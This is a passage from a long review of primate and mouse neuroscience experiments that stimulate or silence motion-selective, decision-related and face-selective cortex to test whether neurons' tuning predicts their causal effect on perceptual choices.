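The monkeys' behaviour is better evidence that the effect was local. In one electrode track the preferred direction reversed abruptly, and stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart, on either side of the reversal, biased the choices in opposite directions. The current also had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. If activity had spread widely through MT, it should have reached the neurons that covered the dots.

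The stimulation experiments show that adding activity to a small group of direction-selective neurons is enough to shift judgements of motion in the direction that their tuning predicts, at least while suitable dots are in view. Each stimulated group probably contains hundreds of cells, so the experiments don't show that any single cell matters. They also don't show that the monkey needs the group to judge motion. Testing that would require lesioning or inactivating MT.

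Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome reported in 1993 that high currents and high pulse rates flatten the psychometric curve, making the monkey worse at telling the directions apart. The usual explanation for the effect of high currents is that they spread to columns with other preferences and dilute the signal. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, saw the same loss of sensitivity when they raised the current from 7.5 to 75 microamps at eight sites. An experimenter who used only the stronger current could easily miss the link between a column's preference and its effect on behaviour.

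### Equal direction tuning, unequal effects

Stimulating about half of the 62 sites had no significant effect, although Newsome and colleagues had selected all of them for consistent direction preferences. Chance and poorly placed electrodes could explain some of the failures. Most MT neurons also prefer a particular binocular disparity, the offset between the two eyes' images that indicates depth. In *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) tested whether this preference could also explain some failures, even though depth was irrelevant to the monkeys' task.

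They stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys with 20 microamps. Every site lay in a stretch of at least 300 micrometres where the neurons had the highest of three ratings for direction selectivity and their preferred directions varied by no more than 45 degrees. For each site, they also measured a disparity tuning index:

(R_max − R_min) / (R_max − S),

where R_max and R_min are the responses to the best and worst disparities and S is the firing without a stimulus. A score near 0 means that depth hardly affects the response, and a score near 1 means that the neurons respond strongly at one depth and barely at all at another. The dots always appeared at a depth that produced a near-maximal response in the main comparison.

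In two monkeys, electrical stimulation affected direction judgements less at MT sites with stronger disparity tuning. Disparity tuning accounted for 48% of the variation between sites in one monkey (r = −0.69) and 27% in the other (r = −0.52). At a site with a disparity tuning index of 0.37, stimulation affected judgements as much as a 38.7% change in motion coherence, but at another site in the same monkey, with an index of 0.87, it had no significant effect.

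DeAngelis and Newsome looked for weaker direction signals at the disparity-tuned sites and found none. Across 571 separate recordings, the strength of direction tuning was unrelated to the strength of disparity tuning. At the stimulated sites themselves, neither the local variation in preferred direction nor the size of the neurons' response explained the result. They had not measured full direction-tuning curves at those sites, so they could have missed a small difference.

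The most convincing control came from one of these two monkeys, which later learned to judge depth. The pattern then reversed, with current shifting depth judgements at strongly disparity-tuned sites but doing little at weakly tuned ones. The current could evidently drive the disparity-tuned columns effectively, but the monkey had made little use of them when judging direction. A column's causal importance therefore depends on the judgement the animal is making, even if its tuning stays the same.

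In the third monkey, however, the correlation was −0.025, and current at strongly disparity-tuned sites often biased its direction judgements. This monkey was also the best of the three at the task without stimulation, with an average threshold of 16.1% coherence against 21.5% and 22.8% for the others. DeAngelis and Newsome think that the animals had learned different strategies. On this account, two relied on columns that respond at any depth, which is simple because the same columns work for every display. The third also used whichever disparity-tuned columns each display activated, and so had more neurons to draw on. Alternatively, the two kinds of column may send their output to different places, but then the wiring would have to differ between animals. With only three monkeys, the link between strategy and skill is suggestive at best.

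Even within one site, the importance of the neurons could change from one block of trials to the next. At a moderately disparity-tuned site, current had the same effect as adding 17% coherence when the dots were at the neurons' preferred depth. The effect disappeared when DeAngelis and Newsome moved the dots to another depth, and returned to 17% when they moved them back. The same tendency was present across 65 data sets, but it was weak (a correlation of 0.37).

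A site's direction selectivity predicts which way stimulation will bias choices, but is a poor predictor of how strongly. A fuller description of selectivity predicts the effect better in a task that depends on more than direction. Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, showed two monkeys a transparent rotating cylinder made of dots. Its front and back surfaces move in opposite directions, so the direction of rotation depends on which motion is in front. A signal for "rightward" or "near" alone would not favour either rotation.

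Krug and colleagues found that stimulation significantly shifted the monkeys' reports at 31 of 48 sites, nearly always towards the rotation that the neurons preferred. Stimulating a site where neurons preferred rightward motion at a near depth produced more reports of anticlockwise rotation, while stimulating a site in the same monkey where they preferred rightward motion at a far depth produced more reports of clockwise rotation. The median effect was 0.42 times the monkeys' threshold, about twice the 0.22 found in an earlier study of depth judgements alone. Neurons with joint tuning for motion and depth, which two of DeAngelis and Newsome's monkeys seemed to neglect, can evidently have a strong influence on judgements when the task requires both.

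### How the brain uses the added signal

We can't tell from the choices alone how the current produces them. It might override the decision on some trials, so that the monkey picks the preferred direction regardless of the dots, and have no effect on the others. Ditterich and colleagues tested this by letting two monkeys answer whenever they were ready. They used 5 microamps and analysed the 15 of 20 sites where the current clearly biased the choices.

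The current sped up the monkeys' choices of the preferred direction by an average of 39 milliseconds in one animal and 37 in the other, and slowed their choices of the opposite direction by 44 and 58 milliseconds. It therefore influenced the decision even on trials when the monkey chose the opposite direction.

Ditterich and colleagues explain this with a race between two running totals. Suppose the choice is between up and down. One total accumulates the firing of up-preferring neurons minus that of down-preferring neurons, and the other accumulates the reverse. The first total to reach a threshold determines the answer and how long it takes. Current in an "up" column makes the first total grow faster and the second grow more slowly, which matches the results.

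The explanation depends on the subtraction. If "up" neurons contributed only to the "up" total, the current would not change the "down" total. "Down" could then win only on trials when its total happened to grow quickly, so the remaining "down" answers would be faster than usual, but they were slower. The subtraction probably takes place after MT, since most MT neurons fire somewhat more, not less, when weak motion in their non-preferred direction appears. In the terms of the toy detector, an "up" neuron has a positive weight for "up" and a negative weight for "down", and recording its preferred direction would reveal only the positive weight.

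Ditterich and colleagues used both choices and response times to estimate the change in motion coherence that would have the same effect as the current. The choices gave estimates of 13.7% coherence for one monkey and 27.7% for the other, and the response times gave 11.6% and 17.4%. The two sets of estimates were almost perfectly correlated across sites (0.97), though those from response times were lower on average. A single added motion signal explains most of the current's effect on both choices and response times.

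A choice between two answers is a coarse measure of what the neurons contribute. In 2002 Nichols and Newsome let monkeys report any direction of motion, and found that stimulation in MT influenced these reports as well. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, which simulates the experiment, describes the dots as moving at 80% coherence in one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Without current, the simulated network estimated the direction almost perfectly at that coherence. The effect of stimulation therefore extends to strong, unambiguous motion and to tasks with more than two permitted answers.

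Fetsch and colleagues tested whether the current also changes a monkey's confidence. After the dots vanished, a third target appeared on half the trials. Choosing it brought a small but certain reward, whereas a direction choice brought a larger reward if correct and a delay if wrong. Monkeys take this sure bet more often when the motion is weak. They are also more accurate when they decline it than when it isn't available, even at the same coherence, so they seem to be judging the quality of their own evidence.

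Stimulating 63 sites, 32 in MT and 31 in the neighbouring motion area MST, did not make the monkeys generally unsure, even though stimulation creates a pattern of activity unlike anything that natural vision produces. With the current on, the monkeys took the sure bet less often when the dots moved in the preferred direction and more often when they moved the other way. Sites where the current shifted choices more also showed larger shifts in betting (a correlation of 0.87). Adding real coherent motion to the display instead of current had largely the same effects.

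To test whether one signal could account for both the direction choices and the sure bets, Fetsch and colleagues fitted the effect of the current in an evidence-accumulation model using only the sure bets. The model then predicted the direction choices well. The bets could also reveal uncertainty, since the monkeys chose the sure bet on 49% of trials with the disruptive 75-microamp current, up from 45%.

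### Did the monkeys see more motion?

If stimulation makes a monkey choose "up" more often, the monkey may be seeing more upward motion. But the current could also bias the decision towards "up", or trigger an eye movement to the "up" target, without changing what the monkey sees.

The eye-movement explanation is the easiest to dismiss. Newsome and colleagues found the effect for many preferred directions and in many parts of the visual field, so no single type of eye movement could account for it. The effect also largely disappeared when the dots lay outside the stimulated neurons' receptive field. If the current had simply triggered an eye movement, the position of the dots should not have mattered.

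An effect on the decision is harder to exclude. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated the lateral intraparietal area, where activity builds up as a monkey decides in this task. The monkeys chose the target favoured by the stimulated neurons more often, chose it faster, and chose the other target more slowly. Ditterich and colleagues had found the same pattern in MT. Shifts in choice and speed alone therefore can't show that the current in MT changed the percept, because a signal added at a later stage can produce the same shifts.

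Confidence is a better test of whether stimulation changes what a monkey sees, but it isn't decisive. The monkeys in Fetsch and colleagues' experiment bet as if the dots' motion had changed, and didn't treat the stimulated trials as unusual. They would have earned more by ignoring the current, but they corrected for it only by choosing the stimulated direction less often on all trials, including those without current. So they either couldn't or wouldn't separate the added signal from the visual one. However, a signal added directly to the running total of evidence might change confidence in the same way, and Fetsch and colleagues say they don't know what the monkeys experienced.

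Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015), in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, tried to separate the stages by changing the size of the reward in the cylinder task. The current shifted the monkeys' choices less when a larger reward was available. In their model, strengthening the visual signal before it combines with the electrical signal would reduce the shift, but raising the decision threshold would not change it, because the signals have already combined by then. This is reasonable evidence that reward affects visual processing. It is weaker evidence about where the current acts, since a stronger visual signal would also reduce the effect of a signal injected directly into the decision.

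Unlike monkeys, people can describe what they see during stimulation. In *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*, Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2011) studied three patients with electrodes implanted in their skulls and found that stimulating the human counterpart of MT could repeatedly produce illusory motion. These electrodes affect far more tissue than a microelectrode in one column, so the patients' reports don't test the effect of stimulating neurons with a particular direction preference. But they show that adding activity to this part of the brain can change visual experience, so a change in what the monkeys saw is the more likely explanation of their choices too.

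## Silencing motion-selective and choice-predicting areas

Electrically stimulating a column of neurons in MT can shift a monkey's judgement of motion, but the monkey might judge motion just as well without that column, or without any of MT. Newsome and Paré tested this in 1988 by destroying part of MT.

### Lesions of area MT

In experiments described in 1990, Newsome and colleagues injected ibotenic acid, which kills neurons, into the part of MT that represents the area of the visual field where the dots would appear. One injection usually destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex. The next day, the monkey's threshold for telling upward from downward motion was three to eight times as high as before, depending on the speed of the dots.

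Two controls show that the damage was specific. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field. When the dots appeared in the intact hemisphere's half, the monkey's thresholds were normal, so it was still motivated and attentive. In the affected half, the monkey could still report the orientation of stationary stripes at the same faint contrast as before the damage. A second monkey showed the same results.

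With daily practice, the first monkey's thresholds returned to normal within a week. In another monkey, several injections destroyed all of MT in one hemisphere. Its thresholds never recovered completely, but the permanent deficit was smaller than that in the first week, so pathways outside MT must have been able to partly compensate for its loss.

A lesion also can't show what MT contributes. Newsome and colleagues consider the extreme possibility that MT has only a permissive role, supplying a steady, nonspecific drive to another area that carries the important direction signals. Their stimulation results count against this, because if the drive were nonspecific, stimulating neighbouring sites would not bias choices in opposite directions.

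### How training changes the importance of MT

A monkey's dependence on MT can change while the tuning of its MT neurons stays the same. Wallisch and Movshon (2008), in *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex*, discuss an experiment by Chowdhury and DeAngelis on depth judgements. Monkeys first learned a coarse task, in which they reported whether a flat surface of dots, surrounded by a cloud of noise dots, was well in front of or well behind the point where they were looking. Injecting muscimol into MT made the monkeys worse at this task.

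The same monkeys then learned a fine task, in which they judged whether a disc of moving dots was in front of or behind a surrounding ring of stationary dots. After this training, similar injections impaired neither task. Recordings showed that learning the fine task had not altered the responses of MT neurons.

Chowdhury and DeAngelis attribute the change to the readout. They propose that MT's signals were unreliable for the fine task, so later stages switched to a better source of depth information and kept using it when the coarse task returned. Wallisch and Movshon suggest area V4 or IT cortex as the new source, since both carry signals about relative depth and have far more neurons than MT. The equivalent in the toy face detector would be lowering a unit's weight without changing its activity. Nobody observed the switch directly, but the results are hard to explain without it.

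Wallisch and Movshon add that these monkeys had also learned to judge motion, which may be why they used MT for depth at all. They speculate that monkeys trained first on textures might never have done so.

Training can also make MT more important. Liu and Pack (2017), in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, found that silencing MT had little effect on monkeys that had learned to judge the direction of drifting gratings (striped patterns). The monkeys then practised with random dots for some weeks. After this, silencing the same sites with muscimol severely impaired their judgements of both dots and gratings, as Laamerad, Liu and Pack (2023) recount in *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex*. The neurons were no more sensitive to gratings than before, and the monkeys were no better at judging gratings when MT was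 working normally.

Liu and Pack think that the monkeys at first relied on lower-level visual areas for gratings, and that practice with dots moved the readout to MT. The effects of this practice were still detectable weeks later, according to McGill University's *Brains are more plastic than we thought* (2017). Both monkeys learned gratings before dots, so the total amount of practice could have contributed to this shift. But in the depth experiment, further training made MT less important.

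These results also limit what we can conclude from the lesions. Newsome and Paré had trained their monkeys on random dots, which drive MT neurons strongly. Monkeys with different training might have depended on MT less.

### Silencing a small cluster with light

Muscimol silences millimetres of cortex, including columns with many different preferred directions, so it tests the importance of the area rather than of neurons with any one preference. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, silenced much smaller groups. They used a virus to give MT neurons in two monkeys the gene for a light-sensitive pump that suppresses firing. On a random half of trials, they shone weak red light on a cluster of neurons with a consistent preferred direction. The light could affect neurons up to about 300 to 500 micrometres from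 the tip of the optical fibre.

Silencing a cluster made monkeys choose the cluster's preferred direction less often, as expected from the stimulation results, but the effect was weak. On trials when the light cut firing by more than 45%, the effect on choices equalled that of removing 2.1% coherence, much less than stimulation had added in Newsome and colleagues' examples. When Fetsch and colleagues analysed whole sessions individually, most showed no reliable effect on behaviour.

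This was partly because the effect faded. In the 10 sessions with at least 800 trials, the shift was equivalent to 3.5% coherence over the first 500 trials. Afterwards it was 0.7%, not significantly different from zero, even though the light reduced the neurons' firing more late in the sessions (40%) than early (28%). The monkeys' confidence, measured with the same sure bet as in the stimulation experiments, was also affected only early on.

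Even in the first 500 trials, the effect depended on how long the dots and the light lasted. On trials shorter than about 350 milliseconds, the shift was equivalent to 4.7% coherence, but on longer trials it was only 0.6%, which was again not significant. This is puzzling because the light suppressed early firing equally on short and long trials, and nothing at the start of a trial indicated how long it would last.

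Fetsch and colleagues speculate that circuits after MT detect the suppressed activity as abnormal within a few tenths of a second and start to rely on other neurons. Learning from rewards is an unlikely explanation, because the monkeys earned slightly more on trials with the light. In one of the same monkeys, the effects of microstimulation had remained stable throughout each session. The brain may be better at replacing a missing signal than at ignoring a false one, but the results could also differ because one method used light and the other used electric current.

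### Choice probability

An MT neuron's response varies from trial to trial even when the dots are identical, and this variation can predict the monkey's choice. Urai and Murphy (2016), in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, credit Britten and colleagues with first describing the phenomenon. Researchers usually measure it with choice probability. They group trials with the same stimulus by the monkey's choice. Choice probability is the chance that, in a random pair with one trial from each group, the neuron fired more on the trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction. Ties count as half. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing doesn't predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly.

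Suppose a neuron prefers upward motion, and a monkey sees the same dots six times. The neuron fires 12, 15 and 18 times on the trials when the monkey answers "up", and 10, 13 and 16 times when it answers "down". The "up" trial has more spikes in six of the nine possible pairs of an "up" trial and a "down" trial, so the choice probability is 6/9, or 0.67. Laamerad and colleagues say the average choice probability in most studies is around 0.55.

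Neuroscientists first read choice probability as a sign that a neuron's fluctuations influence the decision. But shared noise can give a neuron the same choice probability whether or not it has any influence. Suppose a choice depends on whether the summed firing of 1,000 neurons is above or below its average. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, a neuron whose firing has a correlation of ρ with the sum has

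choice probability = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(ρ/√2).

If the neurons fluctuate independently, each has a correlation of only about 0.03 with the sum, which gives a choice probability of 0.51. Real neurons share inputs and therefore some of their noise. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, each neuron's choice probability rises to 0.644. A neuron that shares this noise but adds nothing to the sum has a choice probability of 0.643, which is too close to 0.644 to distinguish in any realistic recording.

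A neuron can also predict choices without driving them because of feedback, since a decision forming elsewhere in the brain can change the activity of sensory neurons. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, recorded from two areas while monkeys judged their own movement. Tuning curves looked similar in both areas, but in the ventral intraparietal area, choice-related signals dominated the tuning, and the neurons' responses to the stimulus did not predict these signals. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* (2023) reports choice probabilities above 0.7 in MT after the moving stimulus had disappeared, while the monkey was waiting to respond. Activity that late can hardly be the motion evidence the monkey used to decide.

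Choice probability can also reflect the movement the monkey is about to make. Laamerad and colleagues divided MT recording sites according to whether reporting the preferred direction required an eye movement towards the neurons' receptive field or away from it. With random dots, the average choice probability was 0.527 at the "towards" sites and 0.488 at the "away" sites, although both carried equally good information about the stimulus. This difference came from training with dots. When the monkeys were tested with gratings, the averages were almost identical before that training (0.513 and 0.512), but were 0.55 and 0.487 after it.

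Through this movement-related activity, MT influenced the choice of eye movement as well as the judgement of motion. After the monkeys had practised with dots, muscimol in MT made them choose targets away from the silenced receptive fields more often, whichever way the stimulus moved. Muscimol had caused no such bias before that practice. Some MT neurons in this standard task therefore evidently fail Parker and Newsome's sixth criterion, that firing should not depend on the movement used to report the decision.

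Hou and colleagues separated the sources of choice signals in MT and V4 by measuring the electrical signals that persist after muscimol stops neurons from firing. Since the silenced neurons could no longer affect the monkey's choice, any remaining choice signal had to come from elsewhere. Before the injections, voltage fluctuations at 30–70 Hz and at 70–150 Hz predicted choices about equally well, with choice probabilities of 0.526 and 0.521. With the neurons silent, the choice probability was still 0.521 for the slower fluctuations but fell to 0.501 for the faster ones.

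Hou and colleagues conclude that the slower signal did not influence choices and that the faster one probably did. The first conclusion is stronger, because the faster fluctuations closely follow the firing of nearby neurons and might lose their choice signal when that firing stops, even if the firing did not influence the decision.

### Silencing MT and LIP in the same task

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a natural place to look for the decision itself. As a monkey decides, activity builds up in the LIP neurons that represent the target it will choose, and builds up faster when the motion is stronger. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and MT in two monkeys performing the same motion task. They then silenced each area with muscimol, which they estimated to reach about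 2.5 millimetres in every direction.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices much better than MT activity did, but silencing LIP barely affected those choices. It did not bias the monkeys towards either target or change how much weight they gave to early and late parts of the stimulus. The large effect of silencing MT was not a general loss of alertness, because performance recovered when Katz and colleagues moved the stimulus out of the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered.

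The drug clearly worked in LIP too. Katz and colleagues recorded the neurons falling silent, and in a separate task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP reduced choices of the target on the affected side by about 9%. They also looked for signs that other areas were compensating, but performance didn't change within or across sessions. In six further sessions they put both targets on the affected side, so the intact LIP in the other hemisphere could help less, and again found no clear deficit.

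The first evidence on the other side came from Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen, who biased monkeys' choices by stimulating LIP. This suggests that LIP can influence the decision. Katz and colleagues reply that the current also activates areas connected to LIP, and that the effects need not involve the accumulation of evidence.

Later silencing experiments did find an effect. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, first mapped the part of LIP where neurons stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement. They then silenced a volume about 1.5 times as large as in Katz and colleagues' study. Two monkeys judged which way dots moved, and two judged which of two flashes came first. Three of the four received muscimol. The researchers gave the fourth a gene for an inhibitory receptor and later injected a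 different drug to activate the receptor.

In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In most sessions the bias had faded almost completely by trial 500, although LIP remained silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. An average over many trials and sessions could therefore miss most of the effect.

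Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that earlier studies left too many LIP neurons active, which would have weakened the effect of silencing and sped up compensation. They also suggest that Katz and colleagues' display, with its conspicuous moving elements, may not have required monkeys to accumulate evidence over time. The second explanation is less convincing, because Katz and colleagues also tried the standard moving dots and found no impairment.

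The two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. Katz and colleagues found no loss of sensitivity, and Jeurissen and colleagues found no consistent loss, but mainly a bias against one side. Two of Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys also preferred treats on the unaffected side in a simple test at the end of the experiment, so LIP may affect how attractive each target is rather than how monkeys judge motion. But Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the intact LIP represents evidence for both answers, so silencing the other should mostly cause a bias even if LIP does accumulate evidence. The experiments show that LIP influences choices, but they don't establish that monkeys need it to judge motion. Either way, LIP's high choice probability poorly predicted how much silencing it would impair performance.

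### Compensation and off-target disruption

Silencing can miss a real contribution if other neurons quickly take over. Jeurissen and colleagues summarize the point as "causation does not imply necessity". Redundant units can compensate immediately, like A and B in the toy detector. The experiments on LIP and on small clusters in MT suggest that compensation can also develop during the test, over hundreds of trials or within a fraction of a second. Examining the earliest trials separately can reveal the missed effect, but not if compensation happens within a fraction of a second.

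The opposite error is to credit the silenced area with a function that another area performs, because the sudden loss of input can temporarily disrupt that other area. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy and colleagues showed that briefly silencing motor cortex in rats severely disrupted learned movements, yet the rats recovered these movements spontaneously after permanent lesions there. Briefly silencing a brain area called Nif in zebra finches also disrupted their song, which likewise recovered after permanent lesions. They traced the disruption to another song area that receives input from Nif, where activity became abnormal at first and then returned to normal within days. Wolff and Ölveczky reviewed this and other difficulties in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018).

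Off-target disruption resembles the "spoofing" that Li and Janson described in artificial networks. Experimenters can replace the missing signal in a network with a less disruptive value, but when they silence a brain area, they can't choose what the next area receives instead.

Recovery after a lesion is therefore ambiguous. Newsome and Paré's first monkey may have recovered because other neurons took over, or because areas connected to MT had stabilised after losing some of their input. Since the monkey practised every day, its recovery doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If a monkey recovered without practice, relearning would be a less likely explanation.

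Off-target disruption is a less plausible explanation for the effects of muscimol in MT, because Liu and Pack tested the same sites before and after training with dots. If losing input from MT automatically disrupted some other area essential for judging motion, silencing MT should have impaired judgements of gratings even before that training.

### Comparing coding and causal effect across the mouse cortex

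Experimenters can silence many parts of the mouse cortex and compare the results with recordings from the same regions. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (2021) describes a task in which mice turned a wheel to report what they saw. Activity across the upper surface of the cortex, especially in primary motor cortex, predicted that a mouse was about to move, but it rose before turns in either direction. Only a few neurons, in frontal cortex, predicted which way the wheel would turn. Behaviour was closely tied to sensory activity in visual and frontal cortex, not to the widespread activity before movement. Silencing either visual cortex or secondary motor cortex, a frontal area, on one side of the brain biased choices away from the stimulus on the opposite side.

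The experimenters also built a model that predicted the mouse's choices from a weighted combination of activity in these two regions. Because visual activity on one side counted against choosing the other side, the model predicted that silencing visual cortex would increase wrong choices, but that silencing the frontal area would not. A further silencing experiment produced results similar to these predictions. Recordings can therefore help predict causal effects when researchers also estimate how the brain combines the activity.

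These weights may change with the animal's strategy. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, analysed imaging and optogenetic silencing of dozens of cortical locations in 54 mice that were accumulating sensory evidence. The mice alternated between an engaged state, in which they followed the stimulus, and two disengaged states, in which they strongly favoured one side. Silencing tended to increase side bias when the mice were engaged and reduce it when they were disengaged. In the engaged state, silencing frontal regions had the clearest effects, and activity there also encoded the mice's choices more strongly than in the disengaged states. Averaging over all trials would mix these opposite effects and could underestimate both.

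## Electrical stimulation of face-selective cortex in monkeys and people

The stimulation experiments in MT relied on neighbouring neurons having similar preferences. Neurons in IT cortex respond to complex objects, and large groups with the same preference are harder to find there. Faces are an exception, because face-selective neurons form fairly large clusters.

### How researchers find face patches

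Researchers usually locate these clusters with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. In a comparison called a localizer, a monkey looks at a small dot while blocks of face images and blocks of other objects appear, each lasting about half a minute. The places that respond reliably more to faces are the face patches.

Macaques have six face patches in the temporal lobe. According to Caltech's announcement of one of the experiments below, the patch furthest back is the least selective and also responds to some other objects, while patches further forward are more specialised for faces. *Comparing visual responses in frontal versus temporal cortex macaque face patch neurons* describes other patches in the perirhinal cortex, also in the temporal lobe, and in the prefrontal cortex.

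The smallest cube of tissue that such a scan measures is often about a millimetre wide, so a localizer shows only the average preference of a large population of neurons. Experimenters need an electrode to learn what the neurons at a particular site prefer.

### Adding a face signal to a noisy image

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, chose their stimulation sites by recording neural activity. They trained two monkeys to report whether a noisy image contained a face. Each image appeared for 54 milliseconds, and the monkey then looked left for "face" or right for "non-face". The non-face images included bodies with the face hidden, and the face images included masks and sculptures, so the monkeys could not have done the task just by detecting living things. They were more than 95% correct on new images without noise,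 so they hadn't just memorised the pictures.

At each site, Afraz and colleagues recorded the combined firing of several neurons and calculated

d′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to non-faces) / √((variance for faces + variance for non-faces) / 2).

If a site fires 30 times on average for faces and 20 times for other images, with a standard deviation of 10 across the images in each group, its d′ is 1. The selectivity index would be 0.2 no matter how much the responses varied, so d′ is a better measure of how well the site separates faces from other images. Afraz and colleagues called a site face-selective if its d′ was above 1.

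They stimulated 31 face-selective sites and 55 other sites with 50 microamps for 50 milliseconds. The current significantly increased "face" answers at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites, when about two would be expected by chance. It did so at only one of the other 55, and that site's d′ was 0.94, just below the cut-off for face selectivity. It never significantly increased "non-face" answers.

The size of the effect also depended on selectivity. Afraz and colleagues measured each shift as the change in the visual signal that would have produced the same shift, as in the MT experiments. They compared this measure with the d′ of the stimulated site and the average d′ of other sites within half a millimetre.

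| Time of current after the image appeared | Correlation with the site's d′ | Correlation with the neighbours' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 ms | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| 50–100 ms | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 100–150 ms | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Visual signals reach IT cortex only after the first of these periods. The same current at the same sites had little effect when it came too early, so it didn't simply push the monkeys towards one answer. "Face" was always the left target, yet Afraz and colleagues found the effect in both monkeys after stimulating the left hemisphere in one and the right in the other, which also makes an eye-movement bias unlikely.

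These results are among the most direct evidence that selectivity predicts causal importance. In MT, direction selectivity poorly predicted the size of the shift, but in IT cortex a site's d′ accounted for about 41% of the variation in size when the current came at 50–100 milliseconds. However, the comparison favours IT cortex, because a wider range of selectivity makes a strong correlation easier to find. The MT researchers stimulated only sites with clear direction preferences, whereas Afraz and colleagues included many sites with no preference for faces.

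Among face-selective sites, the current had a much larger effect where the surrounding sites were also face-selective. Selective neighbours indicate a larger cluster, so the current probably reached more neurons with the same preference. The experiment therefore supports a link between selectivity and behaviour for clusters of neurons, but it doesn't show that the most selective neuron in a cluster has the largest effect.

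### Making identical faces look different

As with the MT results, more "face" answers don't prove that the monkeys saw a face. In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) used a task without a "face" answer. Monkeys saw two images in succession and looked left if the images were identical or right if they differed. When the researchers stimulated a face patch during the second of two identical faces, the monkeys almost always answered "different".

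The effects were as large as 90 percentage points in some sessions, but Moeller and colleagues used currents of up to 300 microamps. That is thirty times the current in Newsome and colleagues' MT experiments, and it must have reached far more tissue.

Even so, the exact position of the electrode mattered. The team's checklist for Nature Neuroscience (2016) lists correlations between the change in accuracy and the face selectivity of the stimulated location, as measured by functional MRI.

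| Images | Sessions | Correlation when the images were the same | Correlation when they were different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (main experiment) | 18 | −0.72 | 0.64 |
| Faces (tested alongside objects) | 14 | −0.54 | 0.70 |
| Apples | 14 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Citrus fruits | 14 | −0.31 | 0.23 |
| Pots | 14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clocks | 14 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The signs differ because the current made the monkeys answer "different" more often, which is wrong for identical faces but right for different ones. This tendency was stronger at more face-selective locations. The current had no effect on judgements of many other objects, so the tendency wasn't a general bias towards looking to the right.

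All four correlations for faces are significant, and none of those for objects is. But with 14 sessions, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship for citrus fruits.

In two sessions, the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on which of 32 faces the monkey saw. If the current had turned every face into one particular face, it should have disturbed judgements of that face less. It seems more likely that the current distorted whatever face was present.

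### Why the current also changes apples and cartoon houses

Selectivity for faces was less useful for predicting which other images stimulation would affect. Stimulation altered judgements of apples, whose round shape is compatible with a face, and of simplified images such as cartoon houses. It even altered judgements of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch.

Doris Tsao, who led the research, told Caltech that the experiment addressed a long-running dispute over whether the brain uses face cells' weak responses to round objects, such as apples and clocks, to perceive those objects. If face patches encode a broader range of shapes, a current could distort an apple's appearance by corrupting information about its roundness. Alternatively, later stages of visual processing may respond to any activity in the patch as if a face were present. The current would then make the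 apple look partly like a face, even if the patch normally contributes nothing to seeing apples.

Activating unit A in the toy face detector likewise changes the detector's answer for images that don't normally activate that unit. So if stimulating face cells changes a monkey's responses to apples, that doesn't show that these cells normally help the monkey see apples.

A shape code in the stimulated patch alone cannot easily explain the effect on objects that did not activate that patch, because it carried no information about them for the current to corrupt. But the patches form a network, and Moeller and colleagues found that these objects did activate the less selective patch at the back. Stimulating a forward patch might therefore disturb information about the object in the back patch. Silencing a face patch is a better test of whether it normally contributes to seeing objects.

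The correlations are another reason to be cautious about the effect on apples. If face cells caused this effect, it should have been larger when the stimulation was near the centre of a patch, but there was no sign of this. The strong currents may have changed judgements of apples partly by exciting other neurons nearby.

### Stimulating a body patch

IT cortex also contains patches that respond more to bodies than to other objects. Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, tested whether stimulating one of these patches affects judgements of bodies in particular. They located the patch in two monkeys with functional MRI and confirmed its selectivity with an electrode before stimulating it in each session. The monkeys sorted noisy images into animals and objects, faces and objects, or houses and objects by looking at one of two targets.

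Stimulating the body-preferring patch with 150 microamps for 150 milliseconds changed how the monkeys sorted animals and objects. But it also changed their choices between faces and objects and between houses and objects, which would not be expected from the patch's preference for bodies. When Kumar and colleagues moved the targets, the effect changed depending on which side of the screen each target was on.

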